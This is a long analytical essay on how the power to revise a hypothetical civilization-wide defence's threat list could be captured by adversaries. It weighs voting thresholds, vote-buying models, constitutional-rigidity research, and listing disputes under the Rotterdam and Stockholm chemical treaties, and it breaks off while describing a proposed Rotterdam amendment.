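# Protecting the Power to Revise a Civilizational Defence's Threat List

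## The threat list and the ways an adversary can capture it

A civilization-wide defensive system is a network of sensors and machines that would detect and stop attacks that could kill very large numbers of people, such as the release of an engineered virus. Nobody has built one, though writers on technology have proposed designs since the 1980s, and smaller systems of the same kind, such as antivirus software and spam filters, are widely used. Every such system works from a *threat list*, the set of definitions that tells it what to detect, block or suppress. Somebody has to be able to change this list, and the authority to add, remove, narrow or reinterpret its entries is the *amendment power*. An adversary who cannot defeat the system itself may target the people who hold that power. *Capture* means gaining enough control over them, through bribery, coercion, deception, infiltration or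 theft of keys, to make or block changes to the list.

### Active shields

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler worried about replicators, microscopic machines that copy themselves and could spread like bacteria. He expected dangerous replicators to be far simpler to design than anything that could stop them, and he thought no fixed wall would hold forever against organised malice. He proposed an active shield, an automated defence whose nanomachines would fight replicators somewhat as white blood cells fight germs.

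Drexler also gave an example closer to existing technology. A defence in space could detect the launch of a thousand missiles, judge it to be an attempted first strike, and try to destroy them. He argued that if the defence fires only at massive flights of missiles, nobody can use it to attack or to blockade space, and no general commands it from day to day. All of that restraint depends on the firing rule, whose threat list has one entry, "massive flights of missiles." If that entry were changed to "any launch," the same lasers would enforce the blockade that the design was supposed to rule out.

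The Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* describes a "multipolar" version of the active shield, meant to guard against both attacks and the danger that whoever runs the shield becomes a threat. In this "mutually suspicious" system, different parties control the many components, which monitor one another as well as watching for attacks. If one misuses force, the rest combine to shut it down. The sensors encrypt what they collect, and people learn nothing from it unless the data meet "pre-agreed criteria", much as a bomb-sniffing dog reports explosives in a bag and nothing else about the bag. The threat list therefore determines which activities the machines stop and whose private information is revealed. Because the components apply the same rules to each other, it also helps determine which of them counts as having gone rogue.

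### Who revises the criteria?

The criteria are pre-agreed, but the Foresight chapter gives no procedure for changing them later. The parties settle the rules, simulate and test them, and then all deploy at the same time. The chapter comes closest to discussing revision in a passage on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's image of technological discovery as drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that brings disaster. The Institute observes that a ball may look grey to some people and silver to others, and may darken with handling until somebody calls it black. A threat list can fall out of date in much the same way. The chapter then calls for open, decentralised problem-solving, but does not explain who decides that a ball is now black or how that decision reaches the shield.

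Drexler's account of active shields has much the same gap. He describes how competitors could develop shields by pitting them against replicators inside sealed laboratories, and he wants a public review before new products leave those laboratories. That review is a kind of amendment step, but it governs what people may make rather than what the shield attacks. He says the institutions in charge should have "great built-in inertia regarding their objectives", so that even opponents can have some confidence in them. This is an argument for making change hard, but he doesn't say how hard it should be or who could still make a change.

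His later work is more specific about permissions. In *Security without Dystopia*, Drexler (2024) sketches a monitoring system in which AI programs search rich data but can report only "specific threat-identifiers", and sensitive actions need the agreement of several key-holders. He does not say who revises the identifiers. The essay builds on structured transparency, the practice of designing information flows so that each party learns only what it should. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020) separates the question of what a flow ought to be from the question of how to enforce it, and addresses the second. The gap may be narrower in that literature than in the writing on shields. *Syft 0.5* (2021), which presents software for the same framework, lists "flow governance" among the framework's elements, and this could well include rules for changing the standards.

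### Why the list has to change

Drexler came close to hoping that the list could be written once and locked. He suggested that automated engineering systems, working a million times faster than people, could in a single year do enough to build a shield reliable against "all physically possible threats", and such a shield would never meet a new weapon. Anders Sandberg, answering a question from Bostrom (1997) by email, thought active shields feasible but unlikely to be perfect. He reasoned from immune systems, which do fairly well against natural pathogens but use a noticeable amount of energy. Even a shield that could stop every possible machine would need a definition of which machines to stop, and no amount of engineering removes that need. This is difficult because the equipment at issue is mostly general-purpose, so a synthesiser that makes a medicine can also make a toxin.

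Attackers adapt, too. Malaria, tuberculosis and herpes all have ways of evading the immune system, as a Foresight Institute chapter on nanomedicine points out, and some cancers escape because they pass for healthy tissue. Ordinary computer security routinely revises its defences because attackers change. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) says a defence should be updated when detection accuracy falls below an acceptable level, intelligence arrives about a new technique, the protected system changes, or an incident exposes a gap.

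Those are mostly reasons to add or sharpen entries, but entries can also be wrong from the start or go stale. In *Mother Nature's 7 Lessons for a Safer World* (Nautilus, 2023), the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest and her co-authors compare the problem to autoimmune disease, in which the body's defences attack the body, and to spam folders that delete legitimate mail. *Agent-Native Immune System* (Shen, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a design for defences built into AI agents, proposes measuring this with an "Autoimmunity Rate", the rate at which the defence intervenes when it should not. On a threat list, the cause would often be an *overbroad entry*, one that makes the system suppress harmless activity. The fix would be to narrow the entry or remove it altogether, which is called *delisting* and is possible only if someone can shorten the list.

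### Why the amendment power draws attack

An attacker who fights the shield directly is at a disadvantage. The defenders have prepared positions, local knowledge, stockpiles and allies, as Drexler says of successful defences in general, and an attacker who wins in one place still faces the shield everywhere else. Amending the threat list to remove a weapon avoids these obstacles, because the new list reaches every component and ends the defence against that weapon everywhere.

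An attack that captures the threat list is hard to notice because nothing breaks. The sensors still work and the machines still pass their tests. The Foresight Institute suggests that a shield might use zero-knowledge proofs, which show cryptographically that a statement is true while revealing nothing else, to demonstrate that its information-gathering fits the agreed criteria. Those proofs would remain valid after a captured amendment, because they would be checked against the attacker's criteria. Mutual suspicion among the shield's components would not help much and could make things worse. If one component kept destroying a weapon the attacker had removed from the list, it would be using force outside the rules, and its neighbours would be correct, under those rules, to shut it down.

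In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov disregarded a warning system that had falsely detected five American missiles. The Foresight Institute uses his case to show how much has depended on individuals, and argues that automated enforcement lacks the friction of people refusing illegitimate orders. If that is right, most of the friction left in an automated shield is whatever its designers put into the amendment procedure.

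The immune-system analogy fails here because no central office can edit the immune memory of the whole human species. Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit (1991), in *Immune Machines*, saw this as a weakness of biology, since each body learns only from the organisms it has met, whereas artificial immune machines could carry a program covering everything that world medicine has ever met. This would greatly increase coverage, but the machines would all share one list. Forrest and her co-authors explain in their Nautilus article that when protected systems are identical, an attack that works on one works on all of them, as a single pest can wipe out a field of one crop.

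If each part of the shield had its own threat list, an adversary would have to capture several amendment procedures instead of one. The Foresight chapter leaves room for this arrangement in its discussion of hypothetical mutual-defence pacts among separately deployed shields. But the lists would diverge, and one shield may then treat as an attack something its neighbour permits or even does. Shields that enforce rules on each other need at least a common core of definitions, and somebody must hold the power to amend that core.

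Software already shows that a channel for updates is also a channel for attack. *Steps towards an Ecology for the Internet* (2025), which imagines protective programs called "antibotties" patrolling networks, notes that operators of today's antivirus tools must keep them up to date and also prevent them from becoming "routes of exploit" themselves. A looser example, from politics, is ThinThread, a surveillance prototype that William Binney worked on at the US National Security Agency. It would have decrypted data about a person only after a judge found probable cause. According to the Foresight chapter, the program was dropped in favour of one without its filtering and encryption, so the safeguard was lost without anyone having to break it. Because no outside adversary captured anything, the case shows how easily authority can override a technical restraint but is little evidence of how hard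 it would be for a hostile outsider to gain that authority.

Anyone with the power to revise the threat list would have to expect adversaries to try to capture it. The Foresight Institute argues that any opportunity to hold power creates competition for it, and that the competition grows with the power. Appointing honest people doesn't solve this, because they can be extorted.

### Forms of capture

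Suppose a shield's list contains this entry: *stop any machine that can make more than a thousand copies of itself outside a sealed laboratory*. An adversary who wants to release such a machine can use the amendment power in at least six ways.

- Deleting the entry: the adversary persuades the reviewers that a newer entry already covers the same machines, and they strike the old one off.
- Narrowing it: the limit goes up from a thousand copies to a billion, while the entry keeps its title and its place on the list.
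- Adding an exemption: a new clause excuses machines registered for cleaning up oil spills, and the adversary registers its own.
- Blocking an addition: someone invents a replicator that builds a different kind of machine instead of copying itself, so that the entry misses it, and delegates in the adversary's pay keep asking for further study.
- Replacing the reviewers: over ten years the adversary gets its own people appointed to the panel that judges proposals, and it leaves every entry alone until they form a majority.
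- Changing the amendment rule: a reform presented as housekeeping moves decisions from an assembly of two hundred to a committee of five, three of whom the adversary controls.

Reviewers can narrow the threat list without changing its wording. If they issue guidance that "copies" means exact copies, the defence will no longer stop a machine whose offspring differ slightly from it. Drexler saw this temptation in arms-control talks, which depend on the meanings of words and where each side has "an incentive to twist meanings to suit itself".

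Some of these routes are easier to detect than others. A deletion is visible to anyone who compares two versions of the list. A blocked addition leaves the list unchanged, and the delegates who asked for more study look careful. Replacing the reviewers or rewriting the amendment rule changes no entries, so an alarm that monitors only the entries does not go off until late. The difficulty of each route also depends on the procedure. Where a change needs a supermajority (a required share of votes larger than one half), blocking it takes fewer votes than approving it. Where approvals are digital signatures and any few keys from a larger group are enough, an adversary can steal keys instead of bribing the people who hold them. If entries expire unless someone renews them, an adversary can remove an entry by blocking its renewal.

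An adversary can also do the opposite, leaving the shield fully armed but directing it at somebody harmless. A government whose factories use one kind of replicator might get a rival's equally safe kind added to the list. Every component of the shield would then destroy the rival's factories, while its operators believed they were preventing a catastrophe. Taken far enough, this abuse leads to the outcome the Foresight Institute admits it fears most, an active shield that amounts to "a permanent military takeover". A procedure that guards only against deletions from the list would not prevent such additions.

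### Two errors

Any procedure for amending the list can go wrong by passing a harmful change, or by blocking a warranted change or approving it too late. An entry approved in six months is no use against a virus that circles the world in six weeks.

Errors in the threat list are separate from a detector's errors in applying it, but either kind can make the defence miss attacks or attack innocent people. Attacks get through when someone wrongly deletes a threat from the list or fails to add a new weapon. Harmless people suffer when an adversary lists their work, and they continue to suffer if a warranted delisting fails.

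Two properties of a procedure correspond roughly to the errors. *Capture resistance* is how much an adversary must control, and for how long undetected, to force or block a change. *Rigidity* is how hard it is to make a warranted change, measured by the chance that the attempt fails and the time it takes. The correspondence is only rough because an adversary who blocks a warranted addition has both captured the procedure and prevented a warranted change.

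Lowering one error tends to raise the other, because the people deciding cannot be certain whether a proposal is harmful or warranted. An adversary will present a harmful deletion as the correction of a mistake, with evidence attached. Even honest experts can disagree about which changes are harmful. The United States put a moratorium on gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more transmissible or more lethal in order to study them, and later rescinded it, and experts still disagree about which decision was the error. A hurdle meant to stop harmful changes therefore obstructs warranted ones too. Suppose the procedure adds one more reviewer, whose agreement every change needs. She may catch a fraud that her colleagues missed. She may also misjudge an honest proposal, be ill the week it arrives, or be in the adversary's pay, in which case her veto alone can keep a new weapon off the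 list. Removing hurdles lets warranted changes through quickly, but also fraudulent ones. At one extreme, a list that nobody can change blocks every amendment, whether harmful or warranted. Drexler's missile shield, which no general commands, is close to that extreme.

This is only a tendency, because a safeguard that helps reviewers tell the two sorts of proposal apart can reduce both errors. For instance, reviewers might test a proposed list against simulated attacks, in something like the sealed laboratories where Drexler wanted to test the shields themselves, and reject it if known weapons get through. Even this test delays warranted changes, and it reveals only weaknesses to attacks that the testers thought to include.

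## Voting thresholds and blocking minorities

The simplest way to make an amendment procedure harder to capture is to require more votes. Under a *k-of-n rule*, any k of n authorized parties can approve a change. Suppose nine delegates share the power to amend a shield's threat list, and seven must agree to any change. A proposal with only six yes votes fails, whether the other three delegates vote no or abstain.

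An adversary who wants to force a change through, with no help from honest delegates, must control seven of the nine. To stop a change, the adversary needs only three, because the other six are one vote short. Those three are a *blocking minority*, the smallest group whose refusal stops a change. In general, forcing takes k members and blocking takes n − k + 1, and

$$k + (n - k + 1) = n + 1.$$

With nine delegates, the number of votes needed to force a change and the number needed to block one always add up to ten, so raising the first by one lowers the second by one. The same arithmetic applies to much larger bodies. An amendment to the US Constitution needs ratification by 38 of the 50 states, so 13 can block it, and the two numbers add up to 51. Those 13 can be small states. According to Law & Liberty's *Scalia and Ginsburg on Constitutional Amendments*, Justice Antonin Scalia once calculated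 that less than 2 percent of the population could prevent an amendment.

### If each delegate might be captured

Counting votes shows what an adversary needs, but not how likely the adversary is to get it. As an illustration, assume that each of the nine delegates has a 0.1 chance of being under the adversary's control, independently of the others. The chance that the adversary controls at least m of them is then

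$$\sum_{j=m}^{9} \binom{9}{j}\, 0.1^{\,j}\, 0.9^{\,9-j}.$$

Setting m to k gives the chance that the adversary can force a change, and setting it to 10 − k gives the chance that the adversary can block one.

| Votes required (k) | Members needed to force | Members needed to block | Chance of a forced change | Chance of a blocked change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 0.00006 | 0.008 |
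| 7 | 7 | 3 | 0.000003 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 8 | 2 | 0.00000008 | 0.23 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 | 0.000000001 | 0.61 |

At a bare majority, an adversary is as likely to force a change as to block a warranted one, and both risks are small. Requiring seven votes makes a forced change about 300 times less likely, but lets an adversary block a warranted change about one time in twenty. Unanimity cuts the chance of a forced change to one in a billion, but makes the adversary more likely than not to hold a veto. The Rotterdam Convention uses a consensus rule close to unanimity for its list of hazardous chemicals.

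The calculation assumes that delegates are captured independently, so that one delegate selling her vote makes it no more likely that any of the other eight has been captured. This is false if several of them answer to the same government or believe the same forged report. When captures are correlated, the tiny figures for forcing are the least reliable. The calculation also assumes that capture is random, whereas a real adversary chooses targets. If three refusals are enough to block, the adversary can look for three delegates with debts or frightened families and spend the whole budget on them.

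The table also leaves out honest mistakes. Suppose, again as an illustration, that each uncaptured delegate has a 0.1 chance of wrongly refusing a warranted change. Each delegate then refuses with probability 0.19, and an opposed change fails with probability 0.016 if five votes are required, 0.24 if seven are required and 0.85 if nine are required.

More delegates can lower both risks. A two-thirds majority requires six votes out of nine, or ten out of fifteen. Under the original assumptions, increasing the number of delegates from nine to fifteen lowers the chance of a forced change from 0.00006 to about 0.0000002 and the chance of a blocked one from 0.008 to about 0.002. This works only if the six new delegates are as hard to capture as the first nine, although even then fifteen people take longer to agree than nine.

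### How large a majority?

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave the classic account of how to choose a voting threshold in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They imagined a person choosing a voting rule before she knows which future votes she will win. She expects *external costs*, the losses that other people impose on her through decisions she opposes. These fall as the required majority grows and reach zero at unanimity, because she can then veto anything that hurts her. She also expects *decision costs*, the time and effort of reaching agreement. These rise with the required majority, steeply near unanimity, because a member whose vote is indispensable can hold out for concessions. The best threshold minimizes the sum of these costs. Buchanan and Tullock concluded that there is nothing special about one-half, and that decisions that can badly hurt the losers should require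 larger majorities.

A harmful deletion from a threat list would impose an enormous external cost, mostly on people who had no vote, which favours a high threshold. But unanimity protects Buchanan and Tullock's chooser only from what the group does to her, not from a virus it has failed to list. For a threat list, the harm done while delegates argue counts as a decision cost. It could be far greater than the cost of the meetings, and it lowers the best threshold.

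How far to lower the threshold depends on how much more harm a forced change would do than a blocked one. With nine delegates, raising the threshold from k to k + 1 prevents forced changes when the adversary controls exactly k delegates, but allows the adversary to block changes when it controls exactly 9 − k. If each delegate has a 0.1 chance of being captured, the added probability of a blocked change is 9^(2k − 9) times the probability of a forced change that is removed. Six votes are therefore better than five if a forced change would do more than 9 times the harm of a blocked one. Seven are better than six only if it would do more than 729 times the harm, and eight are better than seven only above 59,049 times. Somebody who thinks a forced change would be a hundred times worse should choose a threshold of six.

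These break-even points are very sensitive to the assumed capture chance. If that chance were 0.2, they would be 4, 64 and 1,024, and the same person would pick seven. The break-even points may also differ between adding an entry and deleting one, which is a reason to consider separate thresholds for each.

### Buying more votes than the rule requires

Buchanan and Tullock's voters follow their own interests. Groseclose and Snyder (1996), in *Buying Supermajorities*, modelled voters who can be bought. They found that buying more votes than needed can be cheaper than buying the bare minimum when two buyers move in turn and the loser always gets a last chance to attack the winner's coalition. Most earlier models had assumed or predicted that a buyer would pay for only the minimum.

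An adversary can sometimes spend less by bribing more delegates than it needs. Suppose nine delegates decide by five votes, and none cares about the outcome unless paid. The adversary bids first for a change, and a rival who sees the bids will then spend up to $10 million to defeat it. If the adversary buys exactly five delegates, the rival needs to win back only one, so the adversary must pay each about $10 million to be safe from a counter-offer, or $50 million in total. If it buys six, the rival must win back two, so $5 million each is enough and the total falls to $30 million. If it buys all nine, the rival must win back five, so $2 million each is enough and the total falls to $18 million.

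Delegates who dislike the change would want compensation for that too, so the cheapest coalition may not include everyone. Banks (2000), in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, worked out how the best coalition size varies with voters' preferences, and showed that one of Groseclose and Snyder's conditions for a bare majority was wrong. Groseclose and Snyder (2000) admitted the error in their reply, *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions*, and corrected the proposition by adding the assumption that the winning buyer does not bribe every member of her coalition. They maintained that bare-majority coalitions should be rare where votes are for sale, and took Banks's results as further support.

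In the nine-delegate example, a higher threshold makes it more expensive to force a change through and cheaper to block one. If a change needs seven votes, the rival has to win back only three of the nine bought delegates to stop it, so the adversary must pay $30 million in total. Under unanimity, the adversary must pay $90 million. To block a warranted change that defenders would spend $10 million to pass, an adversary who bids first pays $18 million at a threshold of five votes, about $13 million at seven and $10 million at nine.

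All of this assumes a rival who can see the bribes and respond to them. The defenders of a threat list would be more likely to respond with exposure or police protection than with money, but they can do neither if they don't know about the bribes. An adversary who bribes in secret can therefore stop at k delegates and pay each of them very little. So giving the defenders a chance to respond after the votes are known is quite valuable. The model also implies that a vote of nine to nothing isn't necessarily safer than a vote of seven to two, because a careful buyer may have paid for the larger majority.

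### What no coalition can change

The captured-delegate calculation assumes that an adversary has to outvote the honest members, but some of them may already want part of what the adversary wants. Tsebelis (2025), in *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity*, offers a way to account for their preferences. He defines the *core* of a constitution as the set of provisions that nobody can amend, given the voting rule and what the voters prefer.

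In his example, seven legislators stand at points 1 to 7 on a line, and each prefers provisions closer to his or her own point. If five of the seven must agree, the core runs from 3 to 5. A provision at point 3 cannot move left, because legislators 3 to 7 would object, and cannot move right, because 1, 2 and 3 would. If six must agree, the core widens to 2 through 6. In general, if k of n members spaced like this must agree, and k is more than half of n, the core runs from n − k + 1 to k. Its two ends equal the sizes of the blocking minority and the forcing majority.

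The line can also represent an entry on the threat list, such as a limit on how many copies a machine may make of itself, with strict limits on the left and lax ones on the right. The entry is at 3, and changing it takes five of seven votes. Delegates 4, 5, 6 and 7 already think the limit is too strict, so an adversary who wants to move it to 4 can get the fifth vote by capturing only delegate 1. An adversary may therefore need to capture far fewer than k delegates under a k-of-n rule, because honest delegates may provide most of the k votes.

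Tsebelis also considers what happens when members' preferences change. He moves legislators 5, 6 and 7 far to the right, further than anyone stood before, shifts 3 and 4 a little and leaves 1 and 2 where they were. Under the five-vote rule, the only possible amendment is a small step from legislator 3's old position to the new one. Under the six-vote rule, nothing can change, because legislator 2 must agree and has not moved. If the seven were reacting to news of a dangerous weapon, three could be very alarmed and the six-vote rule would still keep the entry unchanged.

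Most entries have more than one adjustable part. Delegates might have to settle both the copy limit and the breadth of an exemption, so their positions would lie on a plane rather than a line. Tsebelis shows that his seven legislators then have no core under simple majority rule, because for every possible provision there is another that four of them prefer. A threat list decided by simple majority could therefore keep changing even if nobody's views did, and whoever set the order of proposals would have great influence. This is a reason to require a supermajority even if bribery is not a concern.

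The same analysis shows that an extra requirement, such as a second chamber's approval, never shrinks the core, and that an alternative procedure never enlarges it. People who want a change will take whichever route is easier. *Constitutional Rigidity Matters* (Tsebelis, 2021) gives the example of the Italian prime minister Matteo Renzi, who wanted to reduce the powers of the Senate. Renzi could have sought two-thirds of both chambers, but the senators would not have agreed, so he took the other permitted route, simple majorities and a referendum, and the voters rejected the change. An adversary could also choose the easier route, so a threat list with two amendment procedures is no better protected against forced changes than it would be with the weaker procedure alone.

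### Do strict rules make amendments rarer?

If Tsebelis is right about the core, constitutions with stricter amendment rules should change less often. Political scientists have tested this, with mixed results. *Social Capital, Institutional Rules, and Constitutional Amendment Rates* lists six studies that found fewer amendments under stricter rules and four that found no effect.

Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, the best-known doubters, argued in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014) that a country's amendment culture, its shared attitudes about whether amending is desirable, predicts constitutional change better than its rules do. According to Tsebelis's *Changing the Rules* (2025), they analysed 790 current and past constitutions and reported that the institutional variables were "never statistically significant" and often had the wrong sign. Higher voting thresholds,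 for example, went with more amendments. The only significant predictor was culture, which they measured by how often the country had amended its previous constitution.

That measure of amendment culture is the weak point. As *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* notes, it treats the United States as having a culture highly resistant to amendment because Americans never amended their first constitution, the Articles of Confederation. But the Articles required every state legislature to agree, so the lack of amendments may reflect the rule at least as much as the culture. Tsebelis objects more generally that countries often keep the same amendment rule when they replace a constitution, so a variable built from the old amendment rate will capture the effect of the rule. He also objects that many of the 790 constitutions belonged to dictatorships, where the written rules may not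 have bound anyone.

For his own test, in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, Tsebelis scored the rigidity of the constitutions in force in 94 democracies in 2013. He added up the share of votes needed in each elected body that must approve an amendment. Greece needs three-fifths in one parliament and a simple majority in another, with an election in between, so it scores 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. Lesser provisions, such as quorums and delays between votes, add or subtract only 0.01. He then compared the scores with how often each country had amended its constitution in its democratic years, which averaged about once every four years.

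Countries with stricter rules passed fewer amendments. An increase of one standard deviation in rigidity was associated with a fall of 0.335 standard deviations in amendment frequency, or a little over 0.06 amendments a year (p = 0.0003). The evidence for a relationship is good, but the relationship is weak, since rigidity accounts for about 11 percent of the variation between countries (0.335 squared).

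Tsebelis (2025), in *Constitutional Rigidity and Amendment Rate*, repeated the exercise with 103 democracies, and his estimates offer a rough guide to choosing a threshold. In the plain linear regression, each extra point of rigidity is associated with 0.284 fewer amendments a year. Raising a single chamber's threshold from one-half to two-thirds adds 0.17 points, which would take an average country from an amendment every four years to one every five. Adding a referendum adds 0.5 points, which would take it to about one every nine. If the estimates are right and describe cause and effect, requiring approval from a second independent body slows change considerably more than moderately raising the majority required in the first.

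Tsebelis doesn't expect a tight fit between the strictness of amendment rules and the frequency of amendments, because a small core allows amendments without causing them. Strict rules should make amendments uniformly rare, while under lax rules some countries should amend often and others hardly ever. He therefore used a model in which rigidity lowers both the average amendment rate and the spread around it. He also asked country experts to rate the importance of each amendment, and his team did the scoring where no expert replied. The model fitted important amendments better than all amendments together.

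The improvement is less impressive than it sounds. For the most important amendments in the 94 countries, the effect on the average rate alone was only borderline (p = 0.07), and nearly all of the better fit came from the effect on the spread of rates. Amendment rates cannot fall below zero, so countries with very low rates will tend to have similar rates whatever the reason for them. The results were also weaker when Tsebelis kept only the 72 countries that scored 8 or more on the Polity index, which rates how democratic a country is. In that sample, the full model for all amendments was no longer statistically significant at the usual level (p = 0.096).

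The two camps also measure different things. Tsebelis's rigidity index and Ginsburg and Melton's have a correlation of just 0.09 across the 66 countries they share. Culture also remains a possible influence. Tarabar and Young's *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?* studied up to 128 constitutional episodes in 54 countries and found higher amendment rates in cultures that are more individualistic and less averse to uncertainty. Once the model included those traits, the previous constitution's amendment rate was no longer statistically significant. However, the data on those traits came originally from surveys of IBM employees in the 1960s and 1970s, which are weak evidence of a nation's attitude to its constitution.

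Tsebelis is probably right that formal rules slow amendment among democracies. The claim that they don't matter at all rests on a measure of culture that partly includes the rules. But most of the variation between countries comes from something other than the rules he measured.

### Relying on a written threshold

This evidence from constitutions is of limited use for a threat list, whose delegates might vote every month on technical questions, some of them urgent. Constitutional scholars also count the amendments that pass, but not the warranted ones that fail or come late. A country that rarely amends its constitution may have little to fix. None of these studies measures secret capture, so they provide evidence about how a high threshold slows change, but little about how well it stops an adversary.

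If a charter requires seven of nine votes to change the threat list, six votes will never be enough as long as officials obey it. How easy it is to get a seventh depends on the delegates' habits. If they always approve what a technical panel recommends, an adversary who captures the panel gets all nine votes without approaching a single delegate. If they prefer never to overrule a colleague, one captured delegate can block a change, although under the charter blocking one should take three.

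The written threshold may also cover only some of the ways the list can change. Dixon (2011), in *Constitutional Amendment Rules*, describes how constitutions change without formal amendment, through court rulings, ordinary statutes and shifts in political practice. She doubts some scholars' view that these substitutes work well enough to make formal amendments largely irrelevant, because the substitutes can be slower and less consistent, and courts have less freedom with a specific rule than with a broad standard. Her distinction suggests that an entry with a numerical limit would be harder to reinterpret than one that bans "dangerous replication." But if one engineer can reissue the guidance on what counts as a copy, an adversary needs to capture only that person to change what even the numerical entry covers.

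## What treaty lists show about consensus and supermajority rules

Constitutions are only loosely comparable to a threat list because they change rarely and seldom deal with technical dangers. Treaties on hazardous chemicals, whales and chemical weapons are more similar. Under each treaty, experts advise on what to list and a conference of governments decides, though the treaties differ in how many governments must agree. But ministries and customs officers apply these lists, rather than machines, and the harm from listing something late usually develops slowly.

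### Chrysotile asbestos

Under the Rotterdam Convention, a treaty with 167 parties, a listed chemical remains legal. Each government must say whether it will accept imports of it, and exporting countries must make sure their exporters follow that decision.

The text of the Rotterdam Convention (2019) gives experts and governments different voting rules. A Chemical Review Committee of government-appointed experts recommends chemicals for the list, and it may decide by a two-thirds vote if it cannot reach consensus. The Conference of the Parties, where the governments sit, may add a chemical only by consensus. In practice, this means that no government present objects, so any one of them can block a listing.

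Chrysotile, or white asbestos, is a mineral fibre that causes lung cancer. The Committee recommended listing it, and in 2006 the governments agreed that it met the treaty's criteria, but by 2025 they still had not listed it. They failed to agree in 2008, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Curtain raiser* for the next meeting, and again in June 2011, according to IISD (2011), which publishes the Bulletin. Canada, long an exporter, was among the objectors in 2011 but later dropped its opposition. Other countries kept objecting, including six in 2023 and six in 2025, and a single objection was enough to block the listing.

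In 2023, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Zimbabwe challenged the data on chrysotile's effects on health and the environment and asked for an assessment of new data, according to the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the Triple Conference of the Parties* (2023). Russia also proposed that the Conference stop considering chrysotile. The EU, which wanted the listing, thought the treaty's criteria left no room for a reassessment. Russia and Kazakhstan are two of the world's largest producers of chrysotile, so they had a commercial reason to object whatever they believed about the science.

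These governments objected openly and nobody needed to capture them, so the case is good evidence of how rigid a consensus rule can be but only indirect evidence about capture. Still, an adversary would have achieved the same effect by winning over just one government.

Chrysotile was one of seven chemicals up for listing in 2023, and the Conference accepted only terbufos, a pesticide. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–12 May 2023* (2023) counted the governments that spoke against each of the other six, and its *Summary report, 28 April* (2025) covered what happened to those chemicals at the next meeting.

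| Substance | Objectors in 2023 | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Paraquat formulations | 7 | Deferred |
| Chrysotile asbestos | 6 | Deferred |
| Iprodione | 6 | Deferred |
| Acetochlor | 5 | Deferred |
| Carbosulfan | 2 | Listed |
| Fenthion formulations | 2 | Listed |

The two pesticides with the fewest objectors were listed in 2025 with every party's support. A consensus rule can therefore delay a listing, possibly for a long time, without blocking it permanently. Governments agreed in 2015 that the fenthion formulations met the criteria, but took another ten years to list them. The counts of objectors may understate the resistance, because a government that opposes a listing can stay silent while another objects.

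### One pesticide under two treaties

The Stockholm Convention restricts or eliminates persistent organic pollutants, toxic chemicals that last for years, travel long distances and build up in living things. Its parties meet in the same fortnight as Rotterdam's, and most governments belong to both treaties. Stockholm's parties also try for consensus, but as a last resort they may list a chemical by a three-fourths majority of the parties present and voting, according to the convention's *Amendments* page.

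In May 2025 both conferences considered chlorpyrifos, an insecticide. The Stockholm parties agreed to eliminate its production and use, with a long list of temporary exemptions. The Rotterdam parties, who only had to decide whether its trade should require notice and consent, could not agree, and on 8 May they deferred the decision to their next meeting.

The Earth Negotiations Bulletin names one opponent at Rotterdam, Russia, which denied that chlorpyrifos met the criteria. The official Rotterdam Convention (2025) draft report, dated a day before the deferral, records several opponents. Some wanted more evidence of harm, and others said their farmers had no affordable substitute for protecting bananas, rice and maize, or for controlling locusts. The report also records a delegate saying that the Stockholm Convention had already listed the chemical.

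The chemical, the month and most of the governments were the same in both cases, yet the weaker measure failed and the stronger one passed. The voting rule may not be the only reason, because the treaties also differ in other ways that make a Stockholm listing easier to accept.

- Exemptions: a government that depends on a chemical can ask for time to replace it. Stockholm's parties granted many such exemptions for chlorpyrifos, whereas a Rotterdam listing bans nothing and so offers little to trade.
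- Opting out: a Stockholm party can declare within a year that it does not accept a new entry, and some parties have arranged that no new entry binds them until they ratify it. A Rotterdam listing binds everyone from the date that the Conference sets.
- Criteria: Stockholm's experts review the hazard itself. Rotterdam's experts check whether at least two countries in different regions have taken regulatory action that meets the treaty's standards.

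The option to vote may still have mattered even if nobody used it, because a government that expects to lose a vote has a reason to settle for an exemption, while a government with a veto can simply refuse. The threat of a vote is credible, since Stockholm's parties voted in 2015 to list the pesticide pentachlorophenol over India's objection. However, Rotterdam's parties have sometimes reached consensus on chemicals that Stockholm had already listed, including two in 2022, so one failure is weak evidence against the consensus rule. The wider record favours Stockholm's rule. Its parties listed all three chemicals that their experts recommended in 2023 and three more in 2025, while Rotterdam's parties listed one of seven in 2023 and two of ten in 2025.

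A threat list could adopt the Stockholm Convention's voting rule more safely than its exemptions. When the parties listed UV-328, a plastics additive, in 2023, they narrowed an exemption for "replacement parts" because they worried that manufacturers would use it to cover new uses. Two years later they reopened the entry to exempt sealant tape and adhesives for aircraft. This may be a sensible compromise for a plastics additive, but on a threat list, an adversary could use the same process to get an exemption for a weapon. Letting countries opt out would be worse, because a virus released in a country that had opted out would spread to others.

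### The attempt to let three quarters decide

Some parties to the Rotterdam Convention have tried to get round its consensus rule. In 2016 twelve African countries proposed changing the article on how the parties amend the treaty's annexes, but their proposal was withdrawn in 2019. Switzerland, Australia and Mali then proposed a different approach, which the secretariat circulated in October 2022, according to the Convention's *Proposed amendments* page. Mali later dropped out and twelve other countries joined, making fourteen sponsors.

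The plan left the consensus rule alone and created a second list, Annex VIII, for chemicals that the experts had recommended but the Conference had failed to list. According to the sponsors' brochure (Rotterdam Convention, 2023), a three-fourths vote could add a chemical to this list if consensus failed. The new rules would apply only to countries that ratified them, and only after three fourths of all parties had done so.

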